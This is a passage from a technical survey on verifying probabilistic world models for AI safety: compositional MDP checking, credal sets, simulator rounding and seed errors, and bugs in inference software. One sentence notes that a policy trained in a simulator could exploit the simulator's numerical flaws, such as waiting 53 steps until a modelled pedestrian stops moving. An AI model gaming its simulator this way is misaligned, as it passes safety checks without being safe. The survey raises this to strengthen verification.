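*Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a Pareto curve for each entrance. The curve contains every achievable combination of exit probabilities in which no scheduler can raise one without lowering another. Computing exact curves was impractical on every benchmark, so the method encloses each curve between an inner and an outer approximation, which give a lower and an upper bound on the final probability. This took 22 seconds on a chain of 2,000 rooms, compared with 258 seconds for checking the whole model at once. It also solved a grid with 660 million states in 141 seconds, where the ordinary method ran out of memory.

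The errors in these approximations also accumulate. When runs pass through the components in one direction only, an error of δ in the first component can contribute up to δ for each of its exits. Errors can grow much more when runs loop. In one example, a component reaches the target with a probability known only to lie between 0.001 and 0.009, and returns to the start with probability 0.99. Dividing by 1 − 0.99 gives a final probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A run enters this component 100 times on average, so an error of 0.008 grows to 0.8.

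Components with more than three exits were difficult in practice, because the curve becomes a surface with one more dimension for each extra exit. On a grid of rooms with two-way doors and 850,000 states, the method timed out after 15 minutes, while the ordinary method took 19 seconds.

*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) instead starts by estimating how likely each exit is to lead to the target, then solves the component only for those values. This method solved a two-way grid of the same size in 32 seconds, but the ordinary method took 15 seconds on the same machine. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) uses string diagrams to determine whether something happens infinitely often with probability 1.

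Components of a driving model exchange speeds and positions, so they have far more than three exits. Three quantities with 100 possible values each give a million entrances and a million exits, which require a matrix with a trillion entries even without open choices. A developer would need a much smaller interface, such as "stopped", "moving slowly" and "moving fast", and would have to prove that it is a sound abstraction.

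### Components that run side by side

In string diagrams, one component finishes before the next begins, but a car's sensor and brakes run at the same time, as do two cars at a junction. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues expect that composing components that run simultaneously needs a much richer interface than the probabilities of reaching each exit.

Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces the full interface with a contract. Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu developed the approach for probabilistic systems in *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (2013). In its basic form, the verifier proves that the first component satisfies an assumption with probability at least p, whatever the second does, and then that the second component satisfies the guarantee with probability at least q in every environment that meets the assumption with probability at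 least p. The combined system therefore satisfies the guarantee with probability at least q, and the verifier doesn't have to build its full set of states.

Using contracts can give a weaker bound than chaining kernels. If a contract assumes only that the sensor reads below 10.8 m with probability at least 0.9, its guarantee must also cover a sensor that errs only when an error is most likely to cause a collision, perhaps because the same vibration disturbs the sensor and the brakes. Full braking fails in 25% of runs. In the worst case, the sensor's errors all occur in the other 75% and each causes a collision, so the bound on the probability of collision is 0.35 instead of 0.3. To recover 0.3, the contract must also state that the sensor's errors are independent of the brakes.

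Someone has to find a suitable assumption. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues point out that the 2013 method can't always do this automatically, though experts on a system often know what to require of each part. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) automates the search by using a coarse version of one component as the assumption and refining it when the proof fails. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends compositional reasoning to models with unknown parameters, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) extends it to models with uncertain probabilities. The tool ScenicProver uses contracts for systems modelled in Scenic.

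## How do probability and Knightian uncertainty combine?

Chaining kernels works when every component returns a single distribution, but the world model in Definition B.1 returns a credal set for each state and action. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, for which the modeller has no probability. ARIA describes imprecise probabilities of reaching a state as the most critical feature for its programme to model.

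*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates credal sets with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing green can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone who assumes that every proportion is equally likely gets 1/3 for green too. If drawing green causes harm and the tolerated risk is 0.4, they would approve the urn even though the probability of harm could be as high as 2/3. A credal set keeps all the possible probability distributions, and a safety proof has to bound the highest probability of harm among them, called the upper probability.

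### A fair coin and an unknown bit

Suppose a car tries to avoid a pedestrian by swerving left or right according to a fair coin flip X. The pedestrian also jumps left or right, and nobody has a probability for that direction, Z. Harm occurs if both go to the same side, that is, if Z = X.

If the pedestrian picks a side without regard to X, and goes left with probability q, the probability of harm is

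```
½ · q + ½ · (1 − q)  =  ½
```

This holds for every q, so we don't need to know q. But if the pedestrian sees which way the car is heading, Z may depend on X. In the worst case they always jump to the car's side, and harm has probability 1.

A semantics has to specify which of these two readings a program has. Write `bernoulli` for the fair coin and `knight` for the unknown bit:

```
let z = knight in let x = bernoulli in return(x = z)
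let x = bernoulli in let z = knight in return(x = z)
```

The two programs should mean the same thing under the reordering law for purely probabilistic programs, because neither draw uses the other's result. But someone who reads the lines as happening in order will see a difference, because in the second program the coin has already landed when the pedestrian chooses.

In Definition B.1, the answer depends on what the state records. If the verifier takes the worst distribution separately in each state, the choice of distribution can depend on everything in that state. So if the state records the swerve before the pedestrian moves, the worst-case probability is 1. To model a pedestrian who can't see the car, the modeller can let the pedestrian choose first and hide that choice from the AI's observations.

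### Why sets and distributions don't combine directly

Semanticists usually represent open choices by a set of outcomes and chance by a distribution. Each construction is a monad, meaning it has a rule for running one program after another, and the result doesn't depend on how we group the steps. To combine the two, we need a way to turn a distribution over sets (chance first, then a choice) into a set of distributions. A distributive law does this while respecting the rules of both monads. Varacca and Winskel, in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, proved that no such law exists, using an idea they credit to Gordon Plotkin.

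The proof uses four abstract outcomes. To picture them, suppose a fair coin decides whether a pedestrian comes from the left or the right, and the pedestrian then chooses to walk or run. A distributive law would turn this into a non-empty set R of distributions over the four outcomes, and would have to give consistent results when we forget part of the outcome.

1. Forget the side. Both results of the coin now lead to the same set, {walk, run}, so the law must return just two distributions, "certainly walk" and "certainly run". Every distribution in R therefore makes walking certain or makes running certain.
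2. Record only whether the outcome is in the pair {left-walk, right-run} or in the pair {left-run, right-walk}. Both results of the coin again leave the same two options, so every distribution in R makes one of the pairs certain.
3. Together, these two facts mean that every distribution in R makes a single outcome certain, such as left-walk.
4. Forget the pace instead. There is no choice left, so the law must return a fair coin between left and right. But no distribution in R gives left a probability of 1/2, which is a contradiction.

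The conflict arises because the law's result doesn't depend on the coin once we forget which side the pedestrian came from. The result then can't include a pedestrian who walks if they came from the left and runs if they came from the right.

Varacca and Winskel also show the problem in a three-line program. The first line sets a variable to 0 or 1 by a fair coin, the second resets it to 0, and the third sets it to 0 or 1 by an open choice. Suppose a scheduler picks one option for each state in which a component starts. If we group the last two lines into one component, that component starts from the coin's result, so the scheduler can choose 0 after heads and 1 after tails. The possible results are then "certainly 0", "certainly 1" and an even chance of each. If we group the first two lines instead, the third line always starts from 0, so an even chance is no longer possible. The meaning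 of the program would therefore depend on how an engineer divided it into modules. *Compositional semantics for new paradigms* (2018) gives the stronger result that no rule makes arbitrary sets of distributions into a monad.

### Convex sets of distributions

The standard repair requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Both groupings of the three-line program then give all distributions on 0 and 1. Varacca and Winskel prove that, for a small programming language, this semantics matches the behaviour of schedulers that may choose at random. Adding the mixtures doesn't weaken a bound on harm, because the probability of harm under a mixture is an average of its probabilities under the members.

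To run a second component after a first, we take each extreme distribution in the first component's set (one that isn't a mixture of others in the set). For each value it can return, we pick any distribution from the second component's set for that value, then average these using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. The result is the convex closure of all such averages.

If the pedestrian chooses first, the extreme distributions are "certainly left" and "certainly right". After either one, the coin makes the probability of harm 1/2, so the set of possible probabilities is {1/2}. If the coin comes first, the only extreme distribution is the fair coin itself. After each coin result, the pedestrian can make the probability of harm anything from 0 to 1, and we may pick a different number for each result, so the average can also be anything from 0 to 1.

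With convex sets, swapping a coin toss and an unknown choice can therefore change a program's meaning, because a `knight` may depend on every earlier draw, even one that the code never passes to it. If a compiler swaps two independent lines to save time, a proof of 1/2 may no longer apply.

The bounds can also become too loose. Suppose the road is wet with probability 1/2, and a car has brake pads of type A or type B, but nobody knows which. Type A fails in 2% of stops on a wet road and never on a dry one, while type B does the opposite. The risk is 1% whichever type the car has. But if the brake component contains its own `knight` and runs after the road condition is drawn, the semantics allows type A on wet roads and type B on dry ones. The upper bound is then 2%, which is valid but too high to prove that the car meets a 1.5% limit. The developer can recover the 1% bound by moving the `knight`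 to the start of the program, but then the brake component is no longer self-contained.

Varacca and Winskel's own solution keeps ordinary sets of choices but replaces distributions with indexed valuations, which give each path through the program its own probability, even if two paths end in the same state. A scheduler's choices can then depend on a coin toss whose result the program has overwritten. But a proof can't delete a coin toss whose result is never used, because the toss still creates two paths.

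### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, set out to keep all the usual laws. They require reordering and discarding, and also hoisting, which moves a draw that both branches make to before the `if`:

```
if b then (let x = t in u) else (let x = t in v)
    =   let x = t in (if b then u else v)          (b doesn't use x)
```

They show that no semantics can satisfy these laws and still tell certain different kinds of uncertainty apart. Applied to the car and the pedestrian, their argument runs as follows:

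```
let z = knight in let x = bernoulli in return(x = z)

=   let x = bernoulli in
    if x then (let z = knight in return(z))
         else (let z = knight in return(not z))

=   let z = knight in let w = knight in let x = bernoulli in
    if x then return(z) else return(not w)
```

The first step swaps the two draws and moves `knight` into both branches. The second step renames one of the resulting draws to w, adds an unused draw to each branch by the discarding law, and moves both draws back out. Harm has probability 1/2 in the first program, but in the last it is certain if z is true and w is false.

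Liell-Cock and Staton's examples use urns. A `bernoulli` draws from an urn with one "true" ball and one "false" ball, and each `knight` draws from a fresh urn with unknown contents. In one program, a single Knightian draw determines whether the result is red or depends on a fair coin, with green for heads and blue for tails. The credal set runs from certainly red to an even chance of green and blue. Another program makes separate Knightian draws for heads and tails, which also allows an even chance of red and green, or of red and blue. Both programs give the same bounds on the probability of each colour. But if green scores 10 points, blue −10 and red 0, the expected score is exactly 0 in the first program and anywhere from −5 to 5 in the second.

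Adding one more natural law makes the unknown bit disappear altogether. Write t + u for a fair coin toss between t and u, and t ⊕ u for an unknown choice between them. Since we know nothing about the urn, swapping the labels on its balls should make no difference, so t ⊕ u = u ⊕ t. Then

```
t ⊕ u  =  (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u)      discarding
       =  (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t)      swapping the labels
       =  (t + u) ⊕ (u + t)      reordering
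       =  t + u                  symmetry of the coin, discarding
```

The unknown choice would have to be a fair coin flip, which is the kind of assumption a credal set is meant to avoid.

#### The construction

Liell-Cock and Staton's solution is to give every unknown a name, as in `knight(a)`. Two draws with the same name have the same answer, and draws with different names may have different answers. The semantics has four parts:

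1. A valuation assigns "true" or "false" to each name, so k names have 2ᵏ valuations.
2. A program denotes a function from valuations to ordinary distributions. A `bernoulli` returns a fair coin under every valuation, and `knight(a)` returns whatever the valuation assigns to a.
3. When one program follows another, the two must have separate names. Each program reads its own part of the valuation, and the distributions chain in the usual way.
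4. The credal set consists of the distributions for all valuations, together with their mixtures.

A program's names form its grade, which is part of its type. This structure is called a graded monad because sequencing programs also combines their grades. Its laws hold because everything is ordinary probability once we fix a valuation. Swapping the labels on an urn now also swaps "true" and "false" for the urn's name, so the argument above no longer turns the unknown into a fair coin.

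For the car and the pedestrian, a pedestrian who doesn't see the car needs one name, a, and harm has probability 1/2 whether a is true or false. A pedestrian who sees the car needs one name for each side the car might take:

| a (if X is true) | b (if X is false) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/2 |
| true | false | 1 |
| false | true | 0 |
| false | false | 1/2 |

The paper's main theorem compares this construction with convex sets. Composing two named programs and then computing the credal set always gives a subset of the set we get by composing their convex sets. When the first component can return m values, using convex sets in effect gives the second component m separate copies of its names. In the brake pad example, a single name gives the correct 1%, while convex sets use one copy for wet roads and another for dry ones.

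A second theorem shows that the construction is maximal. Any further equation between programs would either equate programs with different credal sets or break one of the laws.

Using names adds bookkeeping, because a pedestrian who reacts to a reading with 100 possible values needs 100 names, which have 2¹⁰⁰ valuations. The names also encode assumptions about who knows what, so they belong to the trusted base. If a modeller uses one name for a pedestrian who can see the car, the proof will give a risk of 1/2 for a system whose true risk may be 1.

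The language is also limited to first-order programs with no recursion and finitely many outcomes. A program can use each unknown urn only once, so it can't learn an urn's contents from repeated draws. Loops with an unlimited number of unknowns can produce convex sets with infinitely many corners, which the theory doesn't cover. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest that quasi-Borel spaces might help with functions, since both approaches build on random elements.

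### An implementation in Haskell

In 2026 Liell-Cock and Staton implemented this theory in IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. It translates a program into binary decision diagrams, which evaluate a true-or-false formula by testing one variable at a time. Coin tosses and unknowns both become variables and differ only in that a coin's variable has a fixed probability, while an unknown's probability stays open until someone asks for a bound. Existing tools for discrete probabilistic programs already use such diagrams, so IMP needs no new method of compilation.

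Haskell's type checker rejects a program that draws the same name twice on one path, because the second draw could mean either the old value or a new one. Two branches may share a name, and a `tag` command gives a component fresh names each time the program uses that component.

The library has three ways to compute bounds. The exact method tries every valuation. In one example, a robot makes two moves, each with a probability of success between 0.6 and 0.9, and the method gives a probability between 0.36 and 0.81 that the robot reaches its goal. Each additional unknown doubles the number of valuations, and in general the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

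Interval arithmetic needs only one pass through the diagram, and the range it returns always contains the true one. But it treats the probabilities of "true" and "false" as separate unknowns between 0 and 1, without requiring them to add to 1, so it can lose the precision that the names provide. For the pedestrian who can't see the car, it would return the whole range from 0 to 1.

The last method uses gradients to search for the worst case and can miss it. On a family of Ellsberg urns, the search was accurate only up to nine colours. In another example, a robot has two moves to cross a road, and each move goes forward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The robot scores 10 points for arriving, −10 for stopping in the middle and 0 for staying at the start. The paper gives 4.5 as the worst expected score. But if each forward move takes the robot halfway across and it otherwise stays put,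 the expected score is −2.5 when both probabilities are 0.5. A verifier could use the search to find dangerous cases, but not to prove an upper bound on harm.

IMP can also condition on data. It normalises separately for each valuation and drops any valuation that makes the data impossible. Suppose one of two children is a boy with probability 1/2, and the other's sex is unknown, with no probability assigned. Given that at least one is a boy, the probability that both are is between 0 and 1/2.

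IMP handles only discrete models, so a continuous braking force would first need a sound discrete approximation. The number of unknowns is also fixed before a program runs, because the list of names is part of the program's type. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) extends Dice, another discrete probabilistic language, with unnamed open choices. Liell-Cock and Staton say that noDice has state-of-the-art inference algorithms, but point out that the reordering law fails without names.

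### Components that run in parallel

The same problem affects probabilistic automata, which mix random and open choices and can run side by side, synchronising on shared actions. Each scheduler gives an automaton a trace distribution, a probability distribution over sequences of visible actions. It seems natural to treat two automata with the same trace distributions as interchangeable.

For example, two models describe a pedestrian who hears a horn and then jumps left or right. The decisive pedestrian picks a side when the horn sounds, while the hesitant pedestrian picks one later. On their own, both can produce "horn, left" and "horn, right" with any probabilities that add to 1, so their trace distributions are the same.

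Suppose a car responds to the same horn by swerving left or right according to a fair coin flip. The decisive pedestrian has already chosen a side when the coin lands, so the collision probability is at most 1/2. For the hesitant pedestrian, a scheduler can wait for the coin to land and then choose the car's side, so the worst-case collision probability is 1. Replacing the decisive pedestrian with the hesitant one therefore invalidates a proof of the 1/2 bound, even though no observer could tell the two apart in isolation.

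This failure was already well known when Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager worked out how strict a comparison has to be to avoid it, in *Compositionality for Probabilistic Automata* (2003). Probabilistic simulation survives parallel composition. It requires that the second automaton be able to match every step of the first, state by state. The full version of the paper, *Observing Branching Structure Through Probabilistic Contexts* (2007), shows that simulation is the least strict comparison that both preserves trace distributions and survives composition.

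A weaker comparison can be preserved under composition if it doesn't require whole trace distributions to match. *Revisiting Trace and Testing Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* (2014) defines one that compares the probability of each trace separately. This isn't enough to bound the risk of a collision, which can happen on the left or on the right. Each of these two traces has a maximum probability of 1/2 with either pedestrian, but only the hesitant pedestrian can reach both maxima under the same scheduler.

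Simulation requires more work, because the developer has to relate the states of the two models as well as their visible behaviour. It also works in only one direction here, because the hesitant pedestrian can match every step of the decisive one, but after the horn the decisive pedestrian can go to only one side. A bound for the hesitant pedestrian therefore also holds for the decisive one, so a developer who doesn't know when people make up their minds should prove the bound for the hesitant model.

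## How can the simulator that runs differ from the model that was proved safe?

Developers usually test a world model by running it. For the braking car, they might simulate thousands of stops and compare the stopping distances with measurements from a test track. A good match is evidence about the simulator, but the proof concerns the probability measure that the program denotes.

Suppose the program draws the deceleration from `uniform(4, 8)`, but a bug in the simulator lowers every draw by 1. The real car's deceleration happens to range from 3 to 7, so the simulated stops match the track data and nobody suspects a bug. The proof correctly gives the program a collision probability of 1/4. On the road the probability is 1/2, because half of the range from 3 to 7 lies below 5.

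A simulator can also miss events that happen between its time steps. Even a simulator without bugs computes with finitely many digits and a finite amount of randomness.

### Rounding

Most simulators store real numbers as 64-bit floating-point numbers ("double precision"), which have 53 significant binary digits. Their random numbers often come from an even smaller set. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) lists the grids that common generators use. Python's generator, for example, returns only multiples of 2⁻⁵³.

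This hardly affects the braking program, which sets the deceleration b to 4 + 4u. Exactly a quarter of the possible values of u are below 1/4, but the largest of these gives a deceleration that rounds to 5, and the car stops in time. The simulated collision probability is therefore 1/4 − 2⁻⁵³, about 10⁻¹⁶ too low.

Even so, the total variation distance between the simulated and the real-valued deceleration is 1, because the real-valued deceleration has probability zero of being a floating-point number. The earlier bound on the effect of replacing a component is therefore uninformative. Rounding is harmless here because a tiny difference in deceleration rarely changes whether the car crashes.

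Other models keep magnifying small differences. Suppose x starts uniform between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so x becomes 2x mod 1. In the real-valued model, x is still uniform after any number of steps, so a pedestrian who steps into the road whenever x is at least 1/2 does so at step 60 with probability 1/2.

In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and deletes the first. A starting value that is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³ has at most 53 digits, so x is exactly 0 after at most 53 steps, and the simulated pedestrian never steps out again. *When Chaos Meets Computers* (Li, 2018) also allows starting values from the more closely spaced floating-point numbers near 0. They too always reach 0, after about 53 steps on average and 1,074 at most.

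A random real number has infinitely many random digits, but the simulator runs out of them, even though none of these steps involves rounding. More precision only postpones the problem, but a fresh random draw at each step would supply new digits. The danger is therefore greatest in models that draw all their random values at the start and then run deterministically.

Doubling is an extreme case, but rounding also damages other chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. In the real-valued logistic map, where x becomes 4x(1 − x), almost every starting value gives a path that never settles down and spends half its time above 1/2. *Global Orbit Patterns for Dynamical Systems On Finite Sets* (2009) reports that 596 of 1,000 random starts in double precision ended at 0. Once those 596 runs have reached 0, at most 404 of the 1,000 can be above 1/2, when about 500 should be.

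This happens because rounding can merge two paths that should separate. Merged paths stay together, so the number of reachable states can only fall. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) counted these states exhaustively in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*. Single precision (32 bits) has about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, but after 100 steps of the logistic map, fewer than a million were still reachable. Only 125 were left at the precision of a 16-bit format, and two at the precision of an 8-bit format. Longer runs can therefore give worse statistics, which is a reason to average over many short runs instead. Rounding up or down at random helped in some cases but made no difference to doubling, because doubling involves no rounding.

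These errors can overstate harm or understate it. If harm meant that x was below 1/2, the doubling simulator would overstate it. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) notes that the long-run statistics are often "not terrible approximations", even though every computed path eventually repeats. But nobody has fully explained why, so a safety proof can't rely on those approximations.

Rounding can also lose small contributions to a total. Suppose a simulator using single precision adds a risk of one in a billion at each step. Once the total reaches 1/32, a billionth is less than half the gap to the next number that single precision can represent, so each new sum rounds back to 1/32. After 100 million steps the total should be 10%, but the simulator's total is about 3%.

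### Missing tails

A program can draw an exponential variable by computing −ln U from a uniform random number U. If the smallest positive value of U is 2⁻⁵³, the largest finite result is 53 · ln 2, or about 36.7. A true exponential variable exceeds this with probability about 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small to matter for most safety limits.

The C# generator in Mironov's list is coarser. It returns multiples of 1/(2³¹ − 1), so −ln U never exceeds 21.49. Suppose a drone meets 1,000 independent gusts of wind, each with an exponentially distributed strength of mean 1, and crashes if any gust is stronger than 21.5. The model's crash probability is about 4.6 in ten million. If the tolerated risk is one in ten million, the drone is not safe enough, but it never crashes in the simulator because −ln U can't reach 21.5.

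Even 53 bits are too few to check the smallest figure in the train study by Fränzle and colleagues, a bound of about 10⁻¹⁸ on the probability of a crash. That bound depends on measurement errors of more than nine standard deviations. The Box–Muller method, a standard way to draw normal variables, multiplies √(−2 ln U) by a cosine, where U is a uniform random number. With a 53-bit U, its results never exceed 8.6 standard deviations, so a simulator that used it would never produce such an error.

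Cutting off the tail can also make an infinite average finite. The car whose deceleration was uniform between 0 and 8 had an infinite average stopping distance. If a simulator computes the deceleration as 8U and skips U = 0, the exact average over its grid of U values is about 233 m. A specification that limits the average to 250 m would hold in the simulator but not in the model.

### Too few seeds

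A pseudo-random generator computes all its numbers from a seed. If the seed has 32 bits and everything else is fixed, the simulator has at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different runs. The probability of every event is then a multiple of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose harm has probability 10⁻¹⁰ in the model, and the simulator's generator has 4.3 billion possible seeds. If the generator scatters the harmful runs over the seeds as though at random, we should expect 0.43 harmful seeds. There is then a 65% chance that no seed leads to harm, which would make the simulator's risk zero. Otherwise at least one seed does, and the simulator's risk is more than twice the model's. Running every seed wouldn't reveal the error, because it would give the exact risk only for the simulator.

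For a risk of one in a million, about 4,300 seeds should be harmful, and the typical error is only 1.5%. A developer studying much rarer events can use a longer seed if the generator's internal state is large enough to make use of it.

### Noise that reveals a database

Mironov's main result is about a case in which the program's random draws are part of the deployed system, so their errors cause harm directly. Differential privacy limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised answer f is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

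```
P(f(D) ∈ S)  ≤  e^ε · P(f(D′) ∈ S)
```

The usual way to publish a count privately is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is an exponential distribution with a random sign, scaled by 1/ε. The privacy proof assumes real numbers, but the four general-purpose systems that Mironov examined compute the noise from the logarithm of a floating-point random number, which produces some values several times and skips others. The skipped answers differ between a true count of 0 and a true count of 1, so an answer that is possible for only one of them reveals the true count.

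Mironov calculated how often a single answer rules out one of the two databases. For noise scales between 0.01 and 3, the probability was never below 35%, and it was close to 100% for the smallest scales. With a scale of one million, the proof limits the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two databases to at most 1.000001, but a single answer still ruled out one of them almost 40% of the time. He also attacked PINQ, one of the systems, and reconstructed a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, which together should have revealed almost nothing according to the proof.

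The proof greatly understates the harm here because the harmful event depends on the last digits of the answer, which an attacker can choose to examine. A collision rarely depends on the last digit of a car's speed, but a policy trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors much as an attacker would. For example, it could learn to wait 53 steps, after which the pedestrian controlled by the doubling map never steps out.

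Mironov adds the noise to the true answer and then rounds the sum to a multiple of a power of 2 about as large as the noise scale. His proof for this method accounts for floating-point errors and needs only a slightly larger ε. Rounding the noise before adding it doesn't solve the problem, because two true answers can differ by less than the rounding unit.

Other versions of the flaw lasted much longer. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, carried out a similar attack on normally distributed noise, including the noise used to train neural networks privately. In conference slides, Desfontaines (2023) listed the library OpenDP as fixed and the library Diffprivlib as still vulnerable, with a repair available only for Laplace noise.

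### Simulators that don't repeat themselves

A simulator can also behave differently on the same input. Many developers of self-driving cars use game engines, whose designers care more about speed than repeatability. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal Engine. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes through a T-junction in six scenarios, each run 1,000 times, with different amounts of other work on the same computer.

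They recorded each position every 0.1 seconds and calculated the standard deviation across the repeats. The table gives the largest value for any car or pedestrian at any time. The last column includes only runs that used at most 75% of the computer's capacity, and only the part of each run before a collision.

| Scenario | All results | Up to 75% load, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
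| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | almost 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Chance and colleagues set a tolerance of 1 cm, since a much larger error can turn a collision into a near miss. They argue that rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because the same operations in the same order always give the same rounded result. But a busy computer may run parallel tasks in a different order each time. They suspect scheduling is a major cause, although giving the simulator a higher priority removed only part of the variation.

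A proof about the program can't account for changes in the simulator's behaviour under different computer workloads, because the program denotes one measure and doesn't include the workload. The resulting errors can raise or lower the apparent risk, and they may be rare. In early tests, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a batch of 100 runs would include no errors of that size about 74% of the time.

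Chance and colleagues recommend keeping the load at or below 75% and ending each test at the first collision. In the scenario where a car hit a pedestrian, the path of an uninvolved second car also became unreliable about five seconds after the collision. Developers can still estimate the probability of a first collision if they end runs early, but they get no data on pile-ups, which a specification based on a societal risk curve would need.

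They also recommend fixed random seeds, so that engineers can reproduce a failed test. But 1,000 identical runs from one seed provide only one sample of the model's randomness, so a developer has to vary the seed to estimate the probability of harm.

### Bugs in probabilistic programming systems

A world model written as a probabilistic program also depends on the software that runs it. *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems* (Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues, 2018) examined bug fixes in three such systems, Edward, Pyro and Stan, and found 118 that concerned probabilistic inference. Many of the bugs caused crashes or obviously invalid numbers, but 35 were accuracy bugs, which typically gave wrong but plausible results. Some of these left terms out of a formula, and one counted certain values twice. If the values are data, this can understate the risk of extreme outcomes, just as observing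 a measurement twice does.

The researchers then built ProbFuzz, which generates small probabilistic programs and data from templates, runs them on several systems and compares the results. It found 67 new bugs, of which developers accepted 51 and rejected eight. Only five were potential accuracy bugs. Most of the rest involved data of the wrong shape or parameters outside their permitted range.

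In one generated program, every y was seven times the corresponding x, and the task was to estimate the ratio. Edward, Pyro and an older system, BUGS, gave a mean close to 7, while Stan gave a mean close to 1. If y were a stopping distance, Stan's answer would make the car look far safer than it is. A Stan program should declare a parameter's limits separately from its distribution, but this one didn't do so for another parameter, whose distribution was on the range from 0 to 1. Stan printed warnings, and declaring the limits corrected the answer. The missing declaration is arguably the modeller's mistake, but a proof based on the usual meaning of the program wouldn't detect it.

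Comparing systems can't expose an error that they all share. ProbFuzz also compared only the means of the results, so it could miss the errors that matter most for a safety claim about rare events, which are those that change the tails but not the mean.

In *Storm*, Dutta, Zhang and colleagues (2019) present a tool that shrinks failing programs so the cause of the failure is easier to find. They tested it on 47 programs that had caused failures in Stan or Pyro.

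### Approximate inference

Even software without bugs can compute something other than the distribution the program denotes. When a program conditions on data, sampling from its posterior is often too slow. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, called the guide in Pyro, and adjusts the guide's parameters to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the guide to the posterior.

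This method makes assumptions that users rarely check. One is that the guide gives probability zero to everything the model rules out. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, built a tool that tests this condition without running the program, and applied it to eight examples from Pyro's website. Six passed. Of the other two, one used the inference engine for a different but valid purpose, and one had a bug.

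The bug was in a regression example. The model drew a noise level from the range 0 to 10, but the guide drew it from a normal distribution. The guide therefore allowed negative noise levels, which the model rules out, so the divergence was undefined. An engine can still return parameter values, but they may be meaningless, and the resulting error could raise or lower the estimated risk. Restricting the guide to the same range isn't enough, because it could still produce noise levels arbitrarily close to 0, which makes the divergence infinite.

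In another example from Lee and colleagues, an unknown v has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A sensor reading has a standard deviation of 1 and is centred on 1 if v is positive and on −2 otherwise. The observed reading is 0. The guide is uniform between θ − 1 and θ + 1, and the best choice of θ is 1.

The score estimator, a basic algorithm for variational inference, can't find this value. It estimates how to change θ from how the guide's density at each sampled point depends on θ. But this guide is uniform, and its density is 1/2 at every sampled point whatever θ is. The estimated change is therefore always zero, so if θ starts at 3, it stays there.

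Even the best θ wouldn't make the guide safe to use. Suppose the car crashes if v is 0 or less. A reading of 0 is about 4.5 times as likely if v is positive, so the posterior probability of a crash is about 18%. The best guide covers only the range from 0 to 2, so it gives a crash probability of zero. The divergence is infinite if the guide allows outcomes the posterior rules out, but it can stay finite if the guide omits outcomes the posterior allows, including the harmful ones.

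## How far can agreement between model and simulator be proved?

A proof can rule out many of these errors in advance. An adequacy theorem states that the results of running a program have the distribution that the program denotes. Write run(p, ω) for the result of running program p on the random seed ω, and ⟦p⟧ for the measure that p denotes. For a program without scores or observations, the theorem is that for every event A

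```
P( run(p, ω) ∈ A )  =  ⟦p⟧(A)
```

For a collision in the braking program, both sides are 1/4. The theorem covers every program in the language, so nobody has to repeat the comparison for each new model.

Most adequacy theorems idealise the computer. They assume that arithmetic on real numbers is exact, that random numbers are perfectly uniform and independent, and that a run can take as long as it needs. Three projects have proved related theorems about software that people can actually run:

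- Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (2022), in *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning*, present Zar, a compiler that turns discrete probabilistic programs into samplers.
- Tassarotti and Tristan (2023), in *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, present ProbCompCert, a partly verified compiler for Stan.
- de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, present SampCert, a library of verified samplers for adding private noise.

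| | Zar | ProbCompCert | SampCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Discrete programs with loops and conditioning | A subset of Stan | Samplers in a small language inside Lean |
| Proof assistant | Coq | Coq | Lean |
| Theorem | Samples follow the program's distribution | Three compiler passes preserve the posterior | Samples follow two named distributions |
| Real numbers | None; probabilities are fractions | Floating-point numbers count as exact reals | None; integers and fractions only |
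| Randomness | A perfect stream of bits | Outside the theorem | Uniform bytes from the operating system |
| Trusted base | Coq, its translation to OCaml, a short driver, the random generator | Coq, the parser, the sampling loop, the other compiler passes | Lean, 57 lines of C++, the source of bytes |

### Building samplers from fair coins

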